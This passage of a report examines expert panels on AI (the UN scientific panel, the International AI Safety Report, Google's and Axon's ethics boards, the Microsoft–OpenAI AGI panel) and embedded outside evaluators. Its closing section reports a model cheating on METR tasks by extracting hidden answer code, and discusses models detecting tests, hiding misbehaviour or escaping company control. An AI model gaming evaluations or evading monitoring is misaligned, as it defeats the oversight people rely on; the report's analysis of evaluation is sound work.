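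The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same institution, and no employees of the UN system. Guterres also had to balance gender, region and discipline, and to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The 19 women and 21 men he chose come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists two each from Princeton University and ETH Zurich, the most allowed from one institution. At least eight members have posts at American universities, including those who count as members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis for geographical balance.

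Candidates had to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not disqualify anyone for a particular interest, provide for recusal, appoint anyone to review the disclosures or require the UN to publish them. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, which is a condition of their legal status as UN "experts on mission".

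Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* why the resolution is so vague. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a text with little detail. The AI panel has to write its own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, whereas a plenary of all member governments sets those rules for the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

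### One term for everyone

All 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Because the Assembly did not stagger the terms, the whole panel can change on a single day. The resolution has no rule on reappointment, so the Assembly could reappoint all, some or none of the members. The resolution also has no limit on the number of terms, no reserve list and no procedure for replacing a member who resigns.

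The panel's first months suggest what difficulties replacing all its members at once would cause. Every member was new, and the first report was due in July. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the two co-chairs' account of those months to the Assembly in June. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, recalled "moments of hair-tearing frustration" among 40 people who had never worked together. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, said it was clear from the beginning that the report could not be comprehensive. The members first had to agree on seven working groups, and they did not form a small editorial group to take urgent decisions until after they met in Madrid in April. If the Dialogue of 2029 also falls in the middle of the year, an entirely new panel would have about as little time,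 and only the secretariat would remember how the previous panel worked.

The resolution lets governments in the General Assembly reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel's creation. The UN has scheduled the review for 2027, after the panel's first full annual report and more than a year before the members' terms end. The members will therefore write that report knowing that the governments reading it will soon decide the panel's future. The appointment process offers some protection, because the Secretary-General has to propose new members and the Assembly has to approve them, whereas the Commission does both for the EU panel. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will draw up the next list.

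### Members who work for AI companies

Six of the 40 members work for companies that build AI. Joëlle Barral is at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, the American business software company. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing in Spain. The count excludes academics who have their own firms, such as Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded Lelapa AI in South Africa.

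The EU panel's ban on providers' current staff would probably have excluded all six. The EU has a stronger reason for such a ban, because one adviser's conflict of interest may be enough for a court to annul a decision against a company. The UN panel makes no decisions that companies could challenge, and it can expect to gain more from admitting company employees, since a few firms hold much of the knowledge about advanced models. A ban would also have worked against geographical balance by excluding Tadesse, an Ethiopian who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and has experience of building AI systems there. The resolution gives no reason for admitting company staff. The UN relies on disclosure and on the principle that members serve in a personal capacity.

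Oweke reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies but argued about protecting it from their own influence. He doubts that the panel can be protected from companies when four members have their main jobs at large technology companies in the United States. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford plan, suggested a compromise that would have given industry a separate advisory council and allowed no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group.

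The lack of pay makes the problem harder to solve. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as unpaid, yet Bengio told the Assembly that most members attended two or three meetings a week. Their employers in effect subsidise the panel, and some of those employers make the products it assesses. The UN can hardly ask members to take three years' leave from their jobs without offering them a salary.

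Outsiders also have little way to check how the panel handles its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel's first report includes no declarations by individual members. It lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want published declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

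In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and the acknowledgement does not mean that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. But if a panel publishes its members' interests at the start, newspapers have less to expose later.

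### The objections of the United States and Ukraine

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. The United States did not ask for one, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on another text and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 it contested the AI panel too, asking for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

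The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Newsday reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

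The first of these arguments is weak against this panel because it has no power to regulate and is not allowed to recommend policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its account of the selection does not include how the three reviewing bodies ranked 2,600 people or how Guterres chose among the best of them.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". Neznamov also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Under the resolution, he and Meta's research director must both disclose their jobs, but neither job disqualifies them. The Assembly decided on all 40 names together, so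 Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained on the whole list.

Supporters responded more to the United States than to Ukraine. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and argued that these countries needed a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Spain's representative said that no state could build the necessary frameworks alone. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions and regretted that the vote had been on the list as a whole. In the UN's summary of the meeting, none of the three addressed Neznamov's case. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

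### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. By then they had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers the science of AI and its effects on the economy, security, human rights, culture and other fields. It warns that safeguards are falling behind capabilities, and finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models and that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

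The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The staff who help edit its reports answer to the panel on content, although the United Nations University handles their employment. This gives the members more freedom than IPCC authors have, because governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

The members reached a "broad consensus", but the report states that no member has to endorse every point. It does not identify the points on which they differed, so a reader cannot tell whether the members from Google DeepMind and Meta wanted a stronger warning, a weaker one or no change. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a report towards the centre, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues object that the report leaves out these disagreements although the panel's mandate includes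 documenting them. They also argue that the report relies heavily on evidence from AI developers and organisations close to those developers, even though it warns that developers often assess their own systems.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published little apart from its press release on the Hugging Face break-in, but it plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. Its next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

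### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report does similar work but has a very different structure. It began with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work and agreed to supply the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent home. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers only general-purpose AI and the risks that arise with the most capable systems.

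The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The rules do not require an open call or specify terms of office. The 2026 edition describes a somewhat more collective process, in which the writing team jointly had "full discretion" over the content under the leadership of the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, who still had ultimate responsibility for it.

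Governments take part through a separate Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the Bletchley summit nominates one person, as do the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees comment on drafts but have no veto. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair first seeks consensus and then decides, and members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The UN resolution has no comparable provision for members of the UN panel.

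The advisers whom governments nominate to the *International AI Safety Report* do not have to be independent of those governments or of industry. Many on the UK government's membership list of July 2025 are civil servants, and Japan's nominee is Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony. This is less of a problem for advisers than it would be for authors, because the writers can reject the advisers' comments. The list also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition names only 29 of the earlier 30 nominating countries, and the United States is the one missing. The UN panel has two American members, although their government voted against the appointments.

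Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. None of the report's writers lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. About 30 organisations listed as civil society also reviewed the draft, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The writers consider all the reviewers' comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

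Reviewers see the draft in confidence. In *Shaping Global AI Safety*, AI Forum New Zealand says it set up a special sub-committee for this reason when it was among 80 organisations invited to comment on the 2025 edition. Confidential review lets a company correct an error about its own model before publication. But the Report names the reviewers without publishing their comments or the writers' replies, so readers cannot see whether a warning was softened after a company objected to it. The company does not help decide the final text, however, whereas an employee of the company who sat on the UN panel would.

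### People who serve on more than one body

At least six people have had a formal role in more than one of the three bodies:

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the Safety Report, co-chair of the UN panel, member of the EU panel |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser to the Safety Report, member of the UN panel |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser to the Safety Report, member of the UN panel |
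| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee to advise on the Safety Report (July 2025), member of the UN panel |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Chapter lead for the Safety Report, member of the EU panel |
| Charlotte Stix | Writer for the Safety Report, member of the EU panel |

Five more members of the EU panel reviewed the 2026 edition informally: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (the panel's chair), Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave, José Hernández-Orallo and Marius Hobbhahn. That brings the total to at least 11 people. At least four of the UN's 40 experts and at least eight of the EU's 60 have worked on the Safety Report in some way. The UN's nominee to advise on the report was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The EU's nominee came from the AI Office, which the EU panel advises.

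The overlap has made the bodies' work more consistent. Both reports use the term "evidence dilemma" to mean that governments may act too late if they wait for solid evidence about AI, but may choose badly if they act early. The UN panel also had only a few months to write its first report, so it must have helped that some members had recently summarised much of the same research. The bodies have also divided up subjects. The 2026 Safety Report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

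Overlapping membership makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence. If three panels make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two panels' errors is r, their average is as reliable as that of 3/(1 + 2r) fully independent panels. At a correlation of 0.5, the three count as only one and a half. Nobody can work out the true correlation from membership lists, and experts with no colleagues in common may still make the same mistake after reading the same papers. Even so, a government that finds the same warning in all three bodies' work should not treat it as three separate confirmations.

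Counting people also understates Bengio's influence, because he leads one body and co-leads another. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity, but ask the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traces the report's definition of AI to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that focusing on what AI systems can do hides the responsibility of the people who build them.

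Both criticisms rest on a resemblance between the report and its authors' known views. The same resemblance would appear if the evidence had persuaded the other members, and Bengio needed the agreement of colleagues as different as a philosopher of technology and an expert on children's rights. The division of subjects makes Tucker and colleagues' complaint more important. They find that the UN report treats the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly, including some subjects that the Safety Report had just dropped, though it does have chapters on human rights and the environment.

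Overlapping membership does the least harm when a report summarises a published study, because anyone can look the study up. It matters more when experts judge which dangers deserve attention first, because readers must rely mostly on the experts' authority. The UN panel could reduce the harm without removing anyone by recording dissent, as the Safety Report's 2024 rules allow. Governments could then see where any of the 36 members who took no part in the Safety Report disagreed with the four who did.

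## Panels created by companies: Google, Axon and the panel to confirm AGI

Companies also appoint expert panels to advise on their own products. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set one up in 2018, and Google did so in 2019. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a panel whose verdict would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Google's advisory council

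*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the eight members of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. They were to meet four times that year to discuss the hardest questions raised by Google's AI principles, such as face recognition. Google had adopted the principles in 2018 after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image analysis that could make drone strikes more accurate. The protest was also part of the reason for the council, according to *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019).

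Google picked the members of its council, ATEAC, itself and, as Futurism reported, did not pay them. They included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the company wanted people who knew things it didn't, came from a wide range of backgrounds, and would criticise it bluntly but also listen and change their minds. These are good criteria for a discussion group, but they don't include independence from Google or whether the people most affected by its products would trust the members.

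The second omission caused trouble within days. On 1 April Google employees published a letter demanding that the company remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and wanted people from vulnerable groups at the centre of such work instead. By that evening 855 employees and 143 others had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the letter to 2,476 employees. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. Acquisti had already withdrawn, writing that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him.

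There was a case for including James, since Google's products affect conservatives too and a council that agreed with Google's staff on everything would have added little. MIT Technology Review suggested a less principled motive, that Google wanted to appease right-wing critics, and noted that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. An employee who helped draft the letter argued that James was not simply a conservative voice, because the groups her foundation opposed were the ones faulty AI was most likely to harm.

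Walker's announcement contained no procedure for challenging an appointment or removing a member. Google could keep James and risk more resignations, or drop her and seem to confirm that it was biased against conservatives. It ended the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

The council never met, so it gave Google no unwelcome advice to suppress. Its members had expected to spend a full day, at least a quarter of their time on the council, testing Google's internal draft policy on face recognition. Bryson thought the employees she had spoken to were deeply worried about the technology. The staff who caused the council to close had no seat on it and no formal say in who joined, but Google depended on them more than on its eight unpaid advisers.

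### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

Axon's board lasted four years, long enough to give advice. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's mandate was to advise on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them. Those members suggested later ones, whom the board then approved. By June 2019 the board had 11 members, from fields such as computer science, civil liberties and policing.

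Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon initially invited had declined. In April 2018 some 40 organisations wrote to the new board that its work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. They also wanted the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances. The board regretted the refusals and admitted that it was less diverse than it should be. By 2022, however, its members included Jennifer Lynch, surveillance litigation director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had signed the letter.

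Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, $15,000 in all. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board and help with its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. These sums were probably too small to buy anyone's opinion, though a member who needed the income would have had a reason to stay on the board.

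The board said it had good access to Axon, which had never refused a request for information and whose chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings. At first, Axon's presentations took up so much of the meetings that members had little time to talk to one another. The members saw no ill intent, which makes this a small example of the accidental information overload that Wagner described in environmental rule-making. Axon responded by sending briefings and short videos in advance.

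Confidentiality agreements barred board members from discussing products in development. Members could speak freely about a product once Axon made it public, but had to stay silent about any that Axon abandoned. The public therefore could not see some of the board's most effective work, because products that members persuaded Axon to drop might stay secret permanently.

In June 2019, the board publicly concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It advised Axon to keep the technology off them at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board also asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. But Smith's own promise, as quoted by Complex, was narrower. He said Axon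 would "not be commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time", which did not rule out developing such products.

Axon kept the narrower promise for six years. In December 2025 it began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada (Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). About 50 officers wore cameras that looked for some 7,000 people on police watch lists. The officers did not see the matches; others checked them later at the station. Smith said that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019 and that the technology had become much more accurate. He called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch.

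The board's advice allowed for better technology, so it is hard to call this a simple breach. Axon said accuracy had improved, but it also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can affect accuracy more for people with darker skin, which leaves it in doubt whether the technology met the board's condition of equal performance. The board had also insisted that no jurisdiction adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. Friedman objected that police and a vendor had gone ahead without one, and asked Axon to publish its evaluations. By then Axon had no ethics board to judge whether the technology met the 2019 conditions.

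### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the proposal. The board examined only the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer facing an armed person would otherwise use a gun. It designed a trial with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, elected representatives would have to authorise it, and the police would have to publish a report on every incident. Members then voted on whether Axon should run the trial with all these safeguards.

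Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four in May 2022 against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. The four supporters thought the safeguards reduced the dangers enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shot and killed more than a thousand people a year. The majority agreed that the drones could save lives but did not trust the police to follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Courts often shield officers from liability, and many officers dismissed for misconduct find work at another agency. A careful trial at a well-run agency would show little about what would happen after Axon sold the weapon more widely.

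On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones, which would be stationed in schools and other public places and guided by surveillance cameras. The board had not yet explained its reasoning to the company. The announcement followed the killing of 21 people by a gunman at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May. Board members had briefly mentioned school shootings but had never evaluated that use. Axon told them about the plan shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with it to wait.

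Nine of the 12 members resigned and signed the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), dated 6 June, although an Associated Press story in 2025 counted eight. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI and now a member of the EU's scientific panel. The statement gives the vote as eight to four against the trial, so at least one member who had supported it also resigned. Those who resigned accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before, but objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

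That commitment was one of the operating principles Axon had adopted in 2018. It promised the board "an opportunity to discuss" the pros and cons of any new technology with substantial ethical risks that the company was considering. A late warning hardly gives the board that opportunity, but the promise set no notice period or penalty for breaking it, and only Axon could enforce it. Smith defended the announcement as a way to "initiate a conversation" about a possible solution. He also regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022).

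The resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reports that Smith paused the project on Sunday 5 June, after one member had told Reuters that nine were leaving. Public criticism alone may have been enough to make him pause it, and his statement mentioned only "feedback". However, members can resign only once, and those who do lose the access that made their criticism well informed. By January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public acceptance for armed drones. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots, some of which distract people with noise as loud as a rifle.

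The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led it. The council advises on a limited number of products a year. A year after the council was created, Axon's website had neither its operating principles nor any of its reports, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon later offered a year-end report for 2023 on its web page *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

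The old board's reports survive because the Policing Project also published them. In January 2023, the nine former members also released their reasons for the vote. Their confidentiality agreements let them do so because Axon had announced the drones itself. If Axon had continued the work quietly, the members could have resigned but not told the public why.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

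Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal in OpenAI's founding documents, and the company's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end when OpenAI reached AGI. The charter's definition is too vague to settle a commercial dispute because it does not specify how much work counts as "most", or how to compare a system with the people who do the work now.

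In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Neither company had published the agreement. The reported test concerned the ability to make profits, so somebody would have to forecast them. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence but a poor proxy for it, because a narrow system could make a fortune and a general one could make very little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

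The companies announced a new arrangement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration. Several terms that OpenAI (2025) listed in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* depended on AGI:

| Term of the agreement | When it would end | Who gained if it ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 at the latest | OpenAI |
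| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's cloud | At AGI | OpenAI |
| Sharing of revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Probably OpenAI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft |

OpenAI therefore had several reasons to want an early verdict and Microsoft had several to want a late one, but their interests were not completely opposed. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion that might have gained value if experts had confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI first. Microsoft would also keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The table's revenue entry is uncertain because each company paid the other a share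 of some revenue, so which one gained from a verdict depended on whose payments were larger.

OpenAI also controlled when the panel could act. The experts could reject a premature declaration, but under the published terms neither they nor Microsoft could start a review. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to announce it, perhaps to avoid alarming governments, the panel would have had no declaration to verify.

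The companies never published who would sit on the panel, how they would choose the members or what criteria the members would apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out these gaps a week after the announcement. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had dismissed claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The private contract did define AGI, since the companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Outsiders could not tell whether the definition was still the profit test, which would have required a panel of accountants more than AI researchers.

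Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from those words that the AGI clause no longer applied, and the technology site The Verge read them the same way. OpenAI (2026) said the aims of the change were simplicity and greater predictability.

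The explanation is believable because both companies were raising and spending enormous sums, and neither could plan well around a date that depended on unnamed experts. Fixed dates also divided rights and money, but without requiring anyone to decide what AGI is. Regulators can't avoid safety judgements this way, because they can't replace the question of whether a model is dangerous with a date in 2030.

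### What arbitration could have offered

Commercial arbitration, a private alternative to the courts, already gives companies a standard way to choose who will judge their disputes. Each side usually names one arbitrator, and a third, who presides, is chosen jointly. Under the United Nations' model rules, the first two arbitrators choose the third, or an outside appointing authority does if they can't agree within 30 days. Arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and either side can challenge them on those grounds.

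Microsoft and OpenAI could have used the same method for the AGI panel and published it without revealing commercial secrets. Each would have named one expert, and the two experts would have agreed on a chair. The contract would also have had to define AGI, give the panel access to the models and require written reasons. Giving each company a similar right to open a case would have removed OpenAI's control over the timing.

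Party-appointed arbitrators are not neutral, however. *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (Albert Jan van den Berg, 2011) examined about 150 disputes between investors and states. Most of the cases had no dissent, but in the 34 that did, nearly all the dissents came from the arbitrator appointed by the side that had lost at least part of the case. Arbitrators have little reason to dissent when the side that appointed them wins everything, but if appointments made no difference, some should have dissented anyway because they thought the other side deserved to win. The pattern may come more from selection than from loyalty, since lawyers look for arbitrators whose existing views help their client.

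Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev separated the two explanations in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and varied at random which side had appointed them, so differences in the participants' prior views could not explain the result. The participants tended to favour the side that had supposedly appointed them. They faced neither the stakes of a real case nor the pressure to persuade two colleagues, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The result still suggests that honest experts can lean towards whoever chose them, even if they were not selected for their opinions.

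With one arbitrator leaning toward each side, the chair often decides the case. The choice of chair would also have mattered most for the AGI panel, and the companies would have struggled to find someone who understood the most advanced models but had no ties to either company. In his 2010 lecture *Moral Hazard in International Dispute Resolution*, the arbitrator Jan Paulsson proposed a more thorough remedy, in which the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body. Hiding from the experts which company nominated them might also help, though in a field as small as advanced AI they could probably guess.

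Arbitration fits Google's and Axon's panels less well, because only one party was involved. The police were Axon's customers, and the people officers might point a Taser at had no contract with the company. Letting civil rights groups name half the board would have addressed part of their letter, but Axon could still have ignored the board's advice, whereas courts normally enforce an arbitrator's award. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 have the same weakness if they can report a danger but not require the company to act on it.

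Even a binding panel would not have protected the public's interest in the AGI question. Arbitrators decide only what the parties ask them to, and the parties can settle or change their contract at any time. Google and Axon could each get rid of a panel alone, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI needed each other's consent to drop the AGI clause. Both had agreed to do so by April 2026, and nobody else had a right to insist on a verdict.

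## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let employees of outside organisations work inside the company and publish their findings. Neither company has to act on those findings, so the evaluators' influence depends on how much they can see and how much of it they can publish.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model after training, shortly before its release. METR's June 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows the limits of this approach. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks,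 but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Later that month, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not trust its own estimates of the model's "time horizon" because the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

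METR took some comfort from how obvious Sol's misbehaviour was, because a company that notices cheating would probably notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that evaluators cannot distinguish real improvement from concealment in a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

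Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A company's own staff often use a model long before the public does, and in that time a misaligned model could start running outside the company's control or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models at a much earlier stage of development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the example is a good one.

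Anthropic accepted much of this argument. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### From pledges to agreements

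METR had already tried a broader assessment in the spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies. The study covered one month.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, under which every leading AI company would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

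Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a looser promise than Amodei's or Altman's, since an auditor could do that work from outside the company.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, but that evaluators could study that material and give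 the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

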